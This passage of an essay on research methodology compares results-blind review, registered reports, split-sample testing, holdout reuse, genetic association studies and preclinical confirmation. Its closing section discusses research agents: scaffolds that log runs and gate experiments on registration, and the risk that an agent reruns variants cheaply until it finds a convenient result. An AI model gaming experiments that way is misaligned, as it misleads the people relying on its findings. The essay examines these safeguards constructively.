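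The difference is partly a matter of odds. Jacobs's reviewer started with a 50% belief in a hypothesis, and either result would have moved that belief a long way. Now suppose a journal receives a plan for a new software tool, and only one in ten such tools is really better than the existing ones. The evaluation is as good as before, so it detects a real improvement 90% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time:

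$$P(\text{better} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

$$P(\text{better} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.01$$

The tool will succeed only 13.5% of the time. Otherwise it fails, as the reviewer expected, and their belief in it falls from 10% to 1%. A journal that accepted such plans in advance would mostly publish expected failures.

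Those failures could still be useful. If ten other laboratories are about to try the same idea, a short report might save each of them a year. Waiting for successes also has a drawback, because a third of the tools that succeed in this example are no better than the old ones. Still, the calculation shows why editors hesitate, and it applies equally to a test of an unlikely hypothesis.

### The pilot at *Comparative Political Studies*

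In 2014 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited authors to submit papers without results for a special issue. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) edited the issue and report on it in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, but they are frank about its difficulties. Authors could propose a study they had not yet run or remove the results from one they had finished. The editors received 19 manuscripts. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight manuscripts without review and sent the other ten to reviewers. They published three.

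Most of the submissions were survey or field experiments, and the rest were statistical analyses of other quantitative data. One of the three published papers tested whether images of authoritarian leaders make people in the United Arab Emirates more supportive of the regime, and found no evidence that they do. Another used the lottery that assigns auditors to local politicians in Brazil, and the third was a survey experiment in Poland about the tactics of protest movements. Findley said in Retraction Watch's *We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* that the results were all null in one study and partly null in a second. That is a high proportion for political science, though three papers are too few to estimate a rate.

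The editors had worried about "hypothesis trolling", in which authors list so many hypotheses that some are bound to succeed, but reviewers noticed these lists and rejected them. Reviewers also asked more about theory and local context than the editors were used to, and work without a theory had very little chance of acceptance. This makes sense because reviewers who can't see the results have to judge the argument for expecting them.

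The pilot did not test how reviewers would judge openly exploratory work, though its outcome seems discouraging for exploratory researchers. Reviewers were right to reject long lists of hypotheses with no theory behind them as tests, because they were really searches. They might have treated the same searches differently if the authors had presented them as searches. However, authors were asked in the call for papers to describe their theory and main hypotheses, which left little room for that.

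Nobody submitted a qualitative study, although the editors had tried to reach qualitative researchers. The editors suggest several explanations, including the journal's reputation for statistical work. They had already written in *Can Greater Transparency Lead to Better Social Science?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) that they expected mostly quantitative submissions, because exploratory, historical and case-based research would be much harder to present without results. That article was also an invitation to submit, so it may have discouraged some of the qualitative researchers they hoped to attract.

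There is a good reason for the prediction. A historian who builds an explanation by reading an archive and revising a hunch along the way can list the documents to read, but can't describe the finished argument without saying what was in them. Findley and colleagues distinguish this from a case study that checks whether a pattern already established across many countries holds in one of them. They think reviewers could judge that kind of study without results. Jacobs likewise argues that much qualitative research has features that would make registration credible, such as new evidence that is independent of the old. But his argument is about qualitative tests, and is less helpful to someone still building the explanation.

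### What reviewers made of null results

Even for experiments, reviewers had trouble judging the value of a null result. They repeatedly asked whether the study would advance its field if the hypotheses failed, and they thought it would not for many of the rejected papers and even for one of the three accepted ones. Some reviewers found the theory so implausible that its failure would be no surprise. In other papers, a simpler explanation already seemed likely, or the experiment was so loosely connected to the theory that a null result would discredit only the experiment.

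Authors who expect these objections have reason to choose a question on which failure would be interesting. They could, for instance, test two established theories against each other or take the next small step in a well-studied area. The failure of a brand-new theory would be less interesting. The four guest editors disagreed about whether it would be a loss if authors avoided new theories for this reason. Some wanted political scientists to theorize less grandly and build up a record of failed ideas. Others feared that the discipline would discourage its most ambitious scholars when it still understood too little about inequality, migration and pandemics.

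The journal's regular editors, who had allowed the experiment, were less enthusiastic than the guest editors. Ansell and Samuels (2016) published a cautionary note, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research*, in the same issue and summarized their objections on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. They pointed out that authors could run a study, rewrite the design to suit the findings and then submit it as though the results were unknown. Some reviewers had refused to believe that the submissions were free of results. This worry is fair for finished studies, but much less so for studies that authors run only after acceptance.

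Their other main objection, which is more relevant to exploration, is that the value of much influential research depends on how far its results challenge existing findings, so a journal that ignores results throws away information it needs. That is true, but a journal that selects surprising results will also select false ones, like the third of successful tools that are no better than their rivals. Editors could reduce this problem by asking for a replication before they publish, as Richter and colleagues suggest in physiology. A surprising finding could then still count in an author's favour, but the decision would not be results-blind.

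Ansell and Samuels also warned of "powerful disincentives to even do certain kinds of research" and said their journal was unlikely to repeat results-blind review. The guest editors agreed that this kind of review is an awkward fit for descriptive, exploratory and ethnographic work. They favoured offering it as an option but feared that requiring it would make social science research too uniform.

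The team that ran the Emirates study had a complaint similar to the physiologists'. They were very positive about the review, and as junior scholars they were relieved that their null result would be published. But they felt that early acceptance had constrained them, because they kept to the approved plan even after they had thought of potentially useful changes. The call had allowed deviations that authors documented and explained, so the acceptance itself seems to have discouraged improvisation more than the written rules did.

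*Learning from null effects*, a later proposal in political science, would have scholars post short reports of null results online. This would preserve the results without anyone having to decide that they deserved journal space, but it would give the researcher less credit.

### Continuity acceptance in software engineering

Software engineers have done more than political scientists to adapt the promise of publication to exploratory work. Their first Registered Reports track opened in 2020 at the Mining Software Repositories (MSR) conference, and others followed. Conference reviewers judge the plan, the authors run the study, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* reviews the finished paper.

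Ernst and Baldassarre (2023), in *Registered reports in software engineering*, report that reviewers had particular trouble with two kinds of plan. Qualitative researchers might propose one approach and change it when their interviews contradicted an assumption. Data-mining researchers might try several algorithms on a collection of bug reports to see which worked best, without predicting a winner. In both cases the later analysis depended heavily on the data, so reviewers were reluctant to promise publication based on the plan.

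MSR therefore began to mark some plans with continuity acceptance in 2021. The *Call for Registrations* for the 2026 International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution explains how this differs from in-principle acceptance. For in-principle acceptance, reviewers must agree that either outcome would interest the community and that the methods are sound, while for continuity acceptance they agree only that the study is relevant and that the initial methods seem appropriate. When the authors submit the full paper, reviewers may examine how they implemented the idea and how well the paper explains the results. The organizers try to assign the same reviewers to both stages. Authors get early advice, but the results can still affect the decision.

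At ICSME 2026, only confirmatory studies can receive in-principle acceptance. The organizers explain why with the example of a proposal to predict security vulnerabilities in software using a new generative AI approach. Nobody knows beforehand whether the approach will beat a traditional method such as static code analysis, which examines a program without running it. The organizers welcome negative results, but they expect authors to go beyond "we tried and failed" and explain why the approach failed or what the failure means for later work.

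This is reasonable for the tool, but the rule covers much more. ICSME also classes studies of how or why something happens as exploratory, and gives as an example a completed study of pull-based development, in which programmers propose changes for a project's maintainers to accept or reject. A careful description of how such projects work would be useful whether maintainers accepted most proposals or few, so the concern that a tool might not beat its rival doesn't apply. Reviewers might still hesitate because the researchers could change their approach halfway through, but that is a reason to check how much of each study's plan is settled, which varies between exploratory studies.

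ICSME also asks reviewers to check less in an exploratory plan. Confirmatory plans must meet the usual Stage 1 requirements for detail and quality checks. The only additional criterion for exploratory plans is a description of the dataset, if there is one. Exploratory researchers could often supply quality checks too, and reviewers who saw them might promise more.

SANER, a conference on software analysis and reengineering, offered the same two outcomes in 2025, including the weaker promise. It is harder to establish whether exploratory researchers benefit. Ernst and Baldassarre counted 31 in-principle acceptances from seven conference tracks between 2020 and 2022. By late 2022, 16 finished papers had been submitted and six had been published. Most of the rest were probably still in progress, partly because of the pandemic, and the editors warn that the data may be incomplete. Their count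 does not separate exploratory from confirmatory studies, and no later count appears to do so. It is therefore unknown how often a continuity acceptance ends in publication, or whether failed tools are published less often than successful ones.

In a small survey after the first MSR track, 18 of 25 respondents were comfortable with an early acceptance leading to a journal paper, and six were not. One reviewer disliked having "this burden on my shoulders" so early. All participants said they would submit to such a track again. Ernst and Baldassarre think early advice helps exploratory authors even without a promise of acceptance, such as when a reviewer suggests another dataset. However, Bett, Baldassare and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments*, judge that registered reports suit hypothesis-driven studies best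 and are harder to apply to exploratory or design-oriented ones, which are common in software engineering.

### Publishing the idea before anyone tries it

In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci and Mbaka (2026) call the expectation that a new tool should succeed "misplaced". They want the main software engineering conferences to stop publishing papers in which the same people invent an idea and evaluate it. Authors would instead submit a Registered Proposal with a new idea, the reasons it might work and a detailed plan for evaluating it. The following year, anyone who had carried out the plan could submit a short Results Report. Both would count as full conference papers.

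This scheme would let an inventor receive credit for a good idea even if it failed. The inventor would also no longer be the only one to evaluate the idea, and Massacci and Mbaka expect that most ideas will disappoint when somebody else tests them. They base the scheme on comments from a survey of software engineers about the future of their field, and nobody has tried it.

The scheme would leave some problems unsolved. Reviewers of a proposal would have to distinguish promising ideas from merely novel ones, and without results they might rely on the inventor's reputation, as Scott feared. A team would also need a reason to spend months on somebody else's idea when it will probably fail. Massacci and Mbaka want awards to go to the few ideas that hold up, which would give Results Report authors a new incentive to find that an idea works. And because the proposal must already contain a testable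 idea, researchers would still get no credit for the tinkering that produces one.

### Why a failed method is hard to value

A failed test of a clear hypothesis counts against the hypothesis. When a new method fails, the idea may be bad, but the developer may also have made a programming mistake, chosen poor settings or tried it on unsuitable data. In those cases, the failure rules out only the version tested, and another laboratory could succeed with a small change. Reviewers of the political science experiments had the same problem when they couldn't tell a wrong theory from a bad design.

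The method also changes while the developer works on it. If a journal had agreed in advance to publish Hubel's work on his first electrode advancer, whatever the outcome, the paper would have described a device he no longer used.

A developer can make failure more informative by planning checks in advance. In the vulnerability example, the researchers could hide 100 known flaws in some programs and see how many the tool finds. If it misses most of them, something basic is wrong with the tool. If it finds nearly all of them but does badly on real programs, the hidden flaws probably don't resemble real ones, which other developers would like to know. The researchers could also remove one component at a time to find out which ones matter. Reviewers can judge these checks before anyone knows whether the tool works.

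How much researchers can register also depends on how mature the method is. In 2024 the statistician Georg Heinze and colleagues proposed four phases of methodological research, modelled on the phases of drug development. In the first, researchers propose an idea and support it with reasoning or a proof. In the second they show that it works in a narrow setting, and in the third they try it in a wider range of settings. By the end of the fourth, they understand the method well enough to know when to prefer it and when to avoid it. Accepting a study before its results are known makes little sense in the first phase, where the idea or proof is itself the result, but much more in the later phases, where the method already exists and researchers are testing how well it performs.

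A neutral comparison study is the clearest case of an exploratory project that can be judged before its results are known. In such a study, researchers with no stake in any of the methods compare several existing ones. They can choose the datasets, performance measure and settings before they start, and readers will want to know the ranking whichever method wins. If the methods perform about equally well, users can choose the cheapest or simplest.

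Developers who evaluate their own methods have a reason to choose favourable data. *Replications in Context*, on new statistical methods in political science, warns that methodologists can search through published datasets until they find one or two where the new method gives a different answer from the old. Suppose that two methods are equally good and each has a 50% chance of winning on any dataset. A developer who names three datasets in advance has a one in eight chance that the new method wins on all three. A developer who tries 12 and reports any three wins will almost certainly find them:

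$$P(\text{at least 3 wins in 12}) = 1 - \frac{1 + 12 + 66}{2^{12}} \approx 0.98$$

The same article recommends starting by assuming that the new method makes no difference, and its authors deposited a plan before running their own example. Registration solves the selection problem here without restricting how the developer invented the method.

In 2020 and 2021, machine-learning researchers tried judging proposals in advance at two workshops attached to NeurIPS, one of their main conferences. Authors submitted proposals without experimental results, and if reviewers accepted a proposal, its authors then ran the experiments and wrote them up. This works for a researcher who already knows which model to test, on which data and against which alternative, but it is less useful to one who expects to run an experiment, look at the result and change the model dozens of times before having anything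 to compare.

### What a reviewer can judge in advance

Scholars already judge exploratory projects without results when they award grants and fellowships. Matt Winters, who reviewed for the political science pilot, made this point on The Monkey Cage and thought reviewers should adapt easily to doing the same for journals. This practice shows that experts are willing to make such judgments, but not that they make them well. A funder also risks less embarrassment than a journal, because it pays for the attempt and doesn't have to publish a dull outcome.

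A plan can be detailed without stating a hypothesis. Bett and colleagues describe the Open Science Framework's form for qualitative studies, on which researchers state their aims, research questions, data sources, collection methods, strategy for choosing cases and criteria for stopping. Reviewers could use most of these details to judge a quantitative search too.

Reviewers can start by considering the question and whether a dull answer would still be useful. A marine biologist who measures fish and plankton will produce a record of an ecosystem whatever the results, so a journal could reasonably promise to publish it. A laboratory looking for one protein that predicts athletic talent has a less certain claim to that promise. Reviewers can also assess the search space, which is everything the researchers intend to look through. They can ask why the researchers chose that tissue or archive,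 what it leaves out, and whether other teams have already searched it.

The quality of measurement determines what an empty search would mean. Suppose that five proteins really do change after training, and that the laboratory's method detects each of them independently with the same probability. The chance of missing all five is

$$(1-0.9)^5 = 0.00001 \quad \text{(90\% detection)} \qquad (1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.33 \quad \text{(20\% detection)}$$

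If the laboratory uses the better method and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that there was little to find. With the worse method, it would find nothing a third of the time even if all five changes were real. A reviewer can ask for evidence of detection rates before the search begins, perhaps from samples to which the laboratory has added known amounts of a protein. If the rates are high and the search space is important, a null result may deserve the same promise of publication as one in a confirmatory study.

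Finally, reviewers can ask when the researchers will stop. The 64% chance of a false finding in 20 tests rises to about 95% if the researchers continue to 60. With a stopping rule, reviewers know how large the search could become and researchers can't extend it indefinitely, though the rule doesn't make such a finding true. Interviewers often stop when new interviews no longer add anything, and laboratories can set a limit on samples, money or time. The limit should leave the researchers free to follow a lead. A limit on the total number of animals, unlike one on the minutes per cell, would have let Hubel and Wiesel keep recording from the cell that fired.

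## What it costs to separate exploring from testing

A stopping rule limits the size of a search, but readers still need fresh data before they can believe its results. A researcher who gets these data by holding out part of the dataset has less data for both exploring and testing, and will miss some real effects that the full dataset would have revealed. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the researcher could have listed the hypotheses beforehand.

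### Dividing one dataset

The researcher first splits the data at random, usually into halves. They can follow hunches, change the question and try any number of analyses on one half. They then register a short list of hypotheses from this exploration, with the exact test for each. Finally, they run each test once on the other half, the holdout, using a significance threshold corrected for the number of tests.

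Nobody has to know how many analyses the researcher tried while exploring, because none of them used the holdout. Only the items on the registered list need counting, and anyone can do that. This avoids Wagenmakers's objection that even an honest researcher can't count the ideas they rejected at a glance.

To see the cost, take 400 people, half of whom receive a treatment that truly raises some score by 0.3 standard deviations. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is 2/√400, or 0.1 standard deviations, so the true effect is 3 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, the power with all the data and with half of it is

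$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{400}}{2} - 1.96\right) = \Phi(1.04) \approx 0.85 \qquad\qquad \Phi\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{200}}{2} - 1.96\right) = \Phi(0.16) \approx 0.56$$

The chance of missing the effect rises from 15% to 44%. A researcher with a single hypothesis should therefore register it and use all the data.

Now suppose only one of 100 hypotheses is true, and the researcher doesn't know which. If the researcher lists all 100 in advance and tests them on the full dataset, the Bonferroni correction (the division of the threshold described at the start) requires each p-value to be below 0.0005. The estimated effect must then be more than 3.48 standard errors from zero, and the power falls to 32%.

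Alternatively, the researcher can screen all 100 on one half at the 5% level and test the survivors on the other. The real effect survives the screen 56% of the time, typically in the company of about five false leads. With six tests on the holdout, each must reach 0.05/6, or 2.64 standard errors, and the real effect does so 30% of the time. The overall power is 0.56 × 0.30, or about 17%. (The number of false leads varies, and averaging over it gives closer to 18%.)

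| Strategy with 400 people | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|
| One planned hypothesis, all the data | 85% |
| One planned hypothesis, half the data | 56% |
| 100 planned hypotheses, all the data, Bonferroni correction | 32% |
| 100 hypotheses screened on one half, survivors tested on the other | 17% |

The shorter list makes the final test easier to pass, but not by enough to make up for the smaller sample and the need to pass the screen first. Good judgment doesn't make splitting the better choice here either. If the researcher discards every false lead after the screen and always keeps the real one, the power is 0.56 × 0.56, or 32%, the same as testing the full list with no judgment.

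So splitting the data is worse when the researcher can write out the hypotheses, even if there are 100 of them. It can only help when the right hypothesis would have been missing from the list. If the researcher can think of just ten hypotheses to register, testing them on all the data gives 58% power if the true one is among them and none if it isn't. Splitting gives 17% power, so it does better when the chance that the true one is among the ten is below about 30%. An omics laboratory should usually test the full list, because it can list every protein in its dataset. Splitting may help a political scientist who can't list every definition of an outcome beforehand and may need to redefine it after seeing how people answered a question.

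### What larger samples change

Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, ran this comparison over a range of sample sizes. They also assume that one hypothesis in 100 is true and that a registered plan covers ten. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the split has more than 80% power once the sample reaches about 3,000. The split overtakes the registered plan at about 2,300 people if the plan has a 75% chance of including the true hypothesis, at 1,500 if the chance is 50%, and at 700 if it is 25%. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the split needs 10,000 people or more to reach comparable power.

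They found that splitting the sample into equal halves worked better than a 30/70 split in either direction, and that a 5% screen worked slightly better than a 10% one, because a looser screen lets through more false leads. When people in a sample resemble one another, as neighbours in the same village may, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The researcher then has to assign whole villages to one half or the other, and with 20 people per village, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.2 rises from 3,000 to at least 5,000.

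These results favour splitting partly because the plan stops at ten hypotheses. If the researcher could register all 100 and test them on 3,000 people, the power would be about 98%, compared with 87% for the split. Fafchamps and Labonne limit the plan because researchers keep plans short to avoid a harsh correction, and because they often notice their best hypotheses only after spending time with the data. The second reason is stronger, since a harsh correction on all the data still reduces power less than splitting does.

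### A journal decision between the two halves

Fafchamps and Labonne also propose a way to publish split-sample work, which is relevant to whether journals can judge exploration without its results. The researcher sends the dataset to an independent third party, who scrambles the identifiers, returns one half and keeps the other. The researcher explores the returned half, presents the findings at seminars and submits a paper based on them. Referees can ask for other analyses or outcomes, and the researcher can try them. When the editor is satisfied, the journal accepts the paper on condition that the researcher runs the agreed analysis, unchanged, on the withheld half. The journal publishes those results, whatever they are.

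The editor decides after seeing what the exploration suggested but before anyone knows whether it holds up. This gives the editor more to go on than a vague plan, and the two authors expect editors to be less reluctant to accept papers on this basis. Accepting them is still risky. In the example with 400 people, about 5.5 hypotheses pass the screen on average, and only about one in ten of them is real. An editor who accepted such papers would often publish a list of failed leads, much like the editor who accepts untried software tools.

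Splitting the data also reduces the risk that a referee's request leads to a false finding. Suppose a referee insists on evidence for a mechanism that is false, and the researchers keep trying measures until one seems to show it. In an ordinary article, the false mechanism would be published. With a split, it has only a 5% chance of passing a single test on the withheld half. A registered plan can't offer this protection, because the researchers wrote it before the referee suggested the mechanism.

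The scheme requires researchers to show that they haven't already seen the withheld half. An agency that collects survey data, or a company that owns them, can release half at a time. Laboratories that run their own experiments would have to hand over their data as they collect them. Looking at the withheld half early defeats the purpose of the scheme and is an obvious way to game it.

### Planned tests on everything, discovered tests on half

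Most researchers have a few hypotheses they believe in and hope to find more, and they can test the two kinds differently. *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, by the economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder (2017), studies a hybrid in which researchers register their main hypotheses and test them on the full sample, then use a split sample to look for others. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest the same combination.

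The two kinds of test can share a 5% overall error rate. Suppose the researcher with 400 people has two favourite hypotheses and 98 others to explore, and gives each group half of the 5%. Each favourite then needs a p-value of at most 0.0125 on the full sample. Each hypothesis that survives exploration needs a p-value on the holdout of at most 0.025 divided by the number of survivors.

| Strategy | Power if the true hypothesis is a favourite | Power if it is one of the other 98 |
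|---|---|---|
| Register the two favourites only | 78% | 0% |
| Split the sample for everything | 17% | 17% |
| Hybrid | 69% | 13% |

The researcher gives up nine percentage points on a favourite hypothesis and gains a modest chance of finding something else. The full-sample tests remain valid after the researcher explores half the data, because they were fixed beforehand. This approach seems a sensible default for anyone who has both kinds of question, although with 400 people the chance of a discovery remains small. A researcher who cared more about the other 98 hypotheses could give them a larger share of the 5%.

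### A holdout that can answer more than once

The rule that researchers may use a holdout only once is hard to follow. Someone whose hypothesis fails will want to revise it and try again, but the revision draws on what they just learned from the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the records equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the holdout, and combined the best 500 into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves. Although the analyst had used the holdout only to check individual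 variables, the rule combined hundreds of small correlations that had occurred in both halves by chance.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst can explore the training half freely but can only ask the algorithm for averages, such as the proportion of records that a rule predicts correctly. The algorithm computes the average on both halves. If the two figures are close, it returns the one from the training half, which the analyst already knew, so the analyst learns only that the holdout's figure is similar. If the figures differ by more than a threshold, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the pattern holds in the training half but not in the wider population. The algorithm then returns the holdout's figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

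The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison, so the analyst can't locate the holdout's figure by asking slightly different questions until the answer flips. In the version with a proof, all the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The noise in the comparison has four times the scale of the noise in the answer. The algorithm also shifts the threshold by a random amount, which it redraws after every deduction from the budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the analyst does with the holdout outside the algorithm.

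The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. The same team had connected privacy to overfitting in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). An analyst who learns almost nothing about the individual records in the holdout can't tailor a hypothesis to chance patterns in those records.

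In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the theorem are large. Suppose an analyst wants 100 answers, all correct to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of ten overfitted questions. The theorem then requires a holdout of almost 14 million records. If the 100 questions were fixed in advance, a standard inequality would require about 415 records for the same accuracy and confidence.

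Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in the proof for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings and normally distributed noise, and with 10,000 records in the holdout, the algorithm still prevented the overfitting. When they gave 20 of the variables a real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good prediction rule. The simulation is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover its settings, so a researcher who copies them relies on experience rather than proof. With a few hundred patients, the one-shot rule is still the safe choice.

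A simpler way to limit what leaks from the holdout is to allow only yes-or-no answers. Suppose an analyst can use the holdout to check whether a result fails, up to 100 times, but must stop after two failures. Each history of answers has no failures, one or two, so there are only 1 + 100 + 4,950, or 5,051, possible histories, however the analyst chooses the checks. Each history leads to one next check. If that check would raise a false alarm on fresh data once in a million times, the chance of a false alarm across all this reuse is at most 5,051 in a million, or about 0.5%. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to every history that could have occurred. It also partly addresses the garden of forking paths, because the analyst can count the possible paths without knowing which one they would have taken.

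Dwork and colleagues call their version of this SparseValidate. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts the holdout to yes-or-no answers, to handle more kinds of hypothesis than Thresholdout can. Scientists would use any method they like on the exploratory data, then consult the holdout to confirm their findings before publishing.

### Genome-wide association studies

Human geneticists routinely separate searching from testing. In a genome-wide association study, they compare people with and without a disease at a million or more places in the genome where DNA commonly varies. They usually have no hypothesis about which places matter. A million tests at the 5% level would produce 50,000 false associations, so the field requires a much smaller p-value:

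$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

Researchers then take the variants that pass and test them in a separate group of people, often one that another team recruited elsewhere. They correct the threshold for the number of variants retested, and the effect must go in the same direction as before.

Geneticists apply the strict correction to the entire first cohort instead of splitting it in half. They can do this because they can list every hypothesis, since the list is the set of variants they measured. This was also the better approach in the calculation with 100 hypotheses. The strict threshold alone makes a chance finding unlikely, so the second cohort mainly guards against problems other than chance.

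Suppose a hospital compares its patients with healthy volunteers, and a larger share of the patients come from one ancestral group. Any genetic variant that is more common in that group will appear to be linked to the disease, with a p-value that shrinks as the sample grows. If the researchers split this cohort at random, both halves will have the same imbalance, and the false association will pass a test in the second half too. A cohort from another country probably won't share the imbalance. A holdout from the same dataset protects against chance findings but not against a fault that runs through all the data, like the measurement error in Devezer and colleagues' simulation.

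### Preclinical research

Scientists who test possible treatments in animals have no such routine, though some have argued for one since at least 2014. *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation* (Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl, 2014) describes most of this work as exploratory. A typical article combines many small experiments on molecules, cells and live animals to support a theory of a disease, and the researchers may still be developing their measurements as they use them. Kimmelman and his colleagues want a separate type of confirmatory study, resembling a clinical trial, to test whether a treatment works in animals before patients receive it.

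Exploratory and confirmatory studies should make different mistakes. An exploratory study should be sensitive enough not to miss a useful treatment, even though it will let through many useless ones. A confirmatory study should be specific enough to remove those. Good treatments are so rare among the candidates that most of the promising results will be false even if nobody is biased. Kimmelman and colleagues add that small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect, so an effect that shrinks on replication doesn't prove misconduct.

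This kind of separation can save resources, because laboratories collect the second set of data only for candidates that pass the first stage. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 candidate drugs, ten of which improve some outcome by one standard deviation. It could test every drug on 60 animals and advance those that show a benefit at the 1% level (two-sided). Or it could first try each drug on 20 animals with a lax threshold, which lets through 10% of the useless drugs and about 83% of the good ones, and run the 60-animal test only on those that pass.

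| Approach | Animals used | Good drugs found, out of ten | Useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test for every drug | 60,000 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Quick test, then a thorough test for those that pass | About 26,400 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The staged approach misses one or two more of the good drugs, but it uses fewer than half as many animals and lets through a tenth as many useless drugs. Someone who splits an existing dataset saves nothing on data collection, because all the data has already been collected. How much researchers lose by separating the phases therefore depends a good deal on whether they can wait to collect the second sample.

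The 2014 proposal spares exploratory studies much of the burden. It supports randomization and blinding in both exploratory and confirmatory studies, but argues that large samples and advance registration may harm exploration. Registration would reveal ideas to competitors, and other scientists would learn little from it while the researchers still doubt their own measurements. The proposal also opposes publishing every practice run, but it objects to hiding findings that contradict a theory and suggests databases where others could look those findings up. Dirnagl seems to have become more favourable to registration by 2020, when he proposed his log.

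Mogil and Malcolm Macleod went further and wanted papers on new treatments in animals to include an independent confirmation of the main hypothesis, according to Times Higher Education's *Animal study papers ‘should include independent confirmation’* (2017). Researchers would first explore with little statistical constraint. An independent laboratory would then test the central claim in a large, rigorous study, which Mogil and Macleod call a preclinical trial. The paper would be published only after both stages.

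Tying the phases together in one paper would stop researchers from skipping the confirmation, which is easy when a striking exploratory result is publishable by itself. But a small laboratory would have to find and pay for a partner, and other scientists would wait longer to hear about the finding. Critics could object to this delay as they did to the advice in physiology to hold findings back. If journals didn't publish the paper when the confirmation failed, the scheme would also bring back publication bias at the second stage.

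Mayer, Tuckermann and Muche (2022), in *Could a phase model help to improve translational animal research?*, suggest a more gradual version, with pilot, exploration and confirmation phases modelled on clinical research. The practice has spread slowly. A 2026 review of the *Stroke Action Plan for Europe 2018–2030 (SAP-E)* finds that preclinical research has traditionally lacked confirmatory studies, and calls for them as a step between small experiments and clinical trials. It adds that most experiments use young, male, genetically identical rodents in artificial, pathogen-free housing. A second batch of the same mice would share these limitations, just as a random half of a hospital's patients has much the same ancestry as the other half. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* recommends confirming results in several laboratories,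 which at least varies the people and conditions.

### Where there is too little to divide

Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting the sample when a treatment is so costly that the sample has to be small. A team that can afford an operation for only 40 patients will struggle to detect an effect in 20. Collecting data in stages doesn't help much if every new patient costs as much as the last. Such a team may do better to register its best hypothesis, test it on all the data, and report everything else as exploratory. Analysis blinding can still help the team choose an analysis, because it doesn't require setting any patients aside.

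Large datasets can contain few informative cases too. Suppose that 10,000 people take part in a trial, half of them on a new drug, and eight develop a rare form of liver failure, all while taking it. If the drug were harmless, each case would be equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance of all eight falling in the same group is

$$2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$$

That is strong evidence of harm. If the researchers split the data and four cases land in each half, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. Even a perfect pattern in the holdout can't reach the 5% level, so splitting the trial to guard against false alarms would have hidden a real harm.

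Test data is harder to keep unseen when the dataset is public. Thousands of economists have already analysed the main American labour surveys, so a researcher who sets aside half of one for testing may have learned what it contains from other people's papers. New rounds of these surveys could be released in halves, but that wouldn't help with the existing ones.

When a researcher studies a single historical event, it isn't clear how to divide the evidence between exploring and testing. A historian who wants to explain why the Soviet Union collapsed could read half of an archive, settle on an explanation, write down what the remaining files should contain if it is right, and then open them. A contradiction would be informative, but agreement would be weaker evidence than the same agreement between two random samples, because officials who wrote to one another may have shared the same mistakes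 and excuses. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the remaining files came from a rival ministry or a foreign embassy, which is close to what Jacobs means by new evidence that is independent of the old. The historian could also examine how another empire fell, but that would test a general theory of collapse, and the explanation of the Soviet collapse might be right even if the theory failed.

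## Whether separate exploratory and confirmatory phases carry over to research agents

A historian who has read a whole archive can't forget half of it in order to test a hypothesis on that half. The operator of a research agent can come closer to this by starting a fresh copy of the same model and giving it the hypothesis and the held-out data, but nothing the first copy wrote while exploring. This is one reason to expect separate phases to suit agents better than people. The reasons to expect the opposite mostly concern the supply of fresh data and the speed at which agents work.

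### What agents make cheaper

A registration that takes a scientist hours, such as an entry in the Animal Study Registry, takes an agent almost no time because it can send the information directly to the registry's software. The software around the model, or scaffold, can prevent an experiment from starting until the registry confirms the entry.

The scaffold can also record every run, including those the agent leaves out of its write-up. This partly answers Wagenmakers's point about ideas that researchers reject at a glance, because an agent can only look at a graph by sending it to the model, and the scaffold can log that too. The log won't show every idea that influenced the model, but it should give a better count than a person's memory.

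Agents can also rerun many studies with little effort. In simulation or machine learning, generating new data may take only new random numbers and some computing time, so an agent could test each promising lead on data that did not exist while it was exploring.

But cheap reruns also make it easier to search for a convenient result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tried 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the respondent has just seen. The versions differed in the model, prompt, question and other details. Some showed strong anchoring in language models, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. The paper is about people who experiment on AI agents, but a research agent has the same opportunity. Another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas having to pay human participants discourages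 most psychologists from running thousands of variants.

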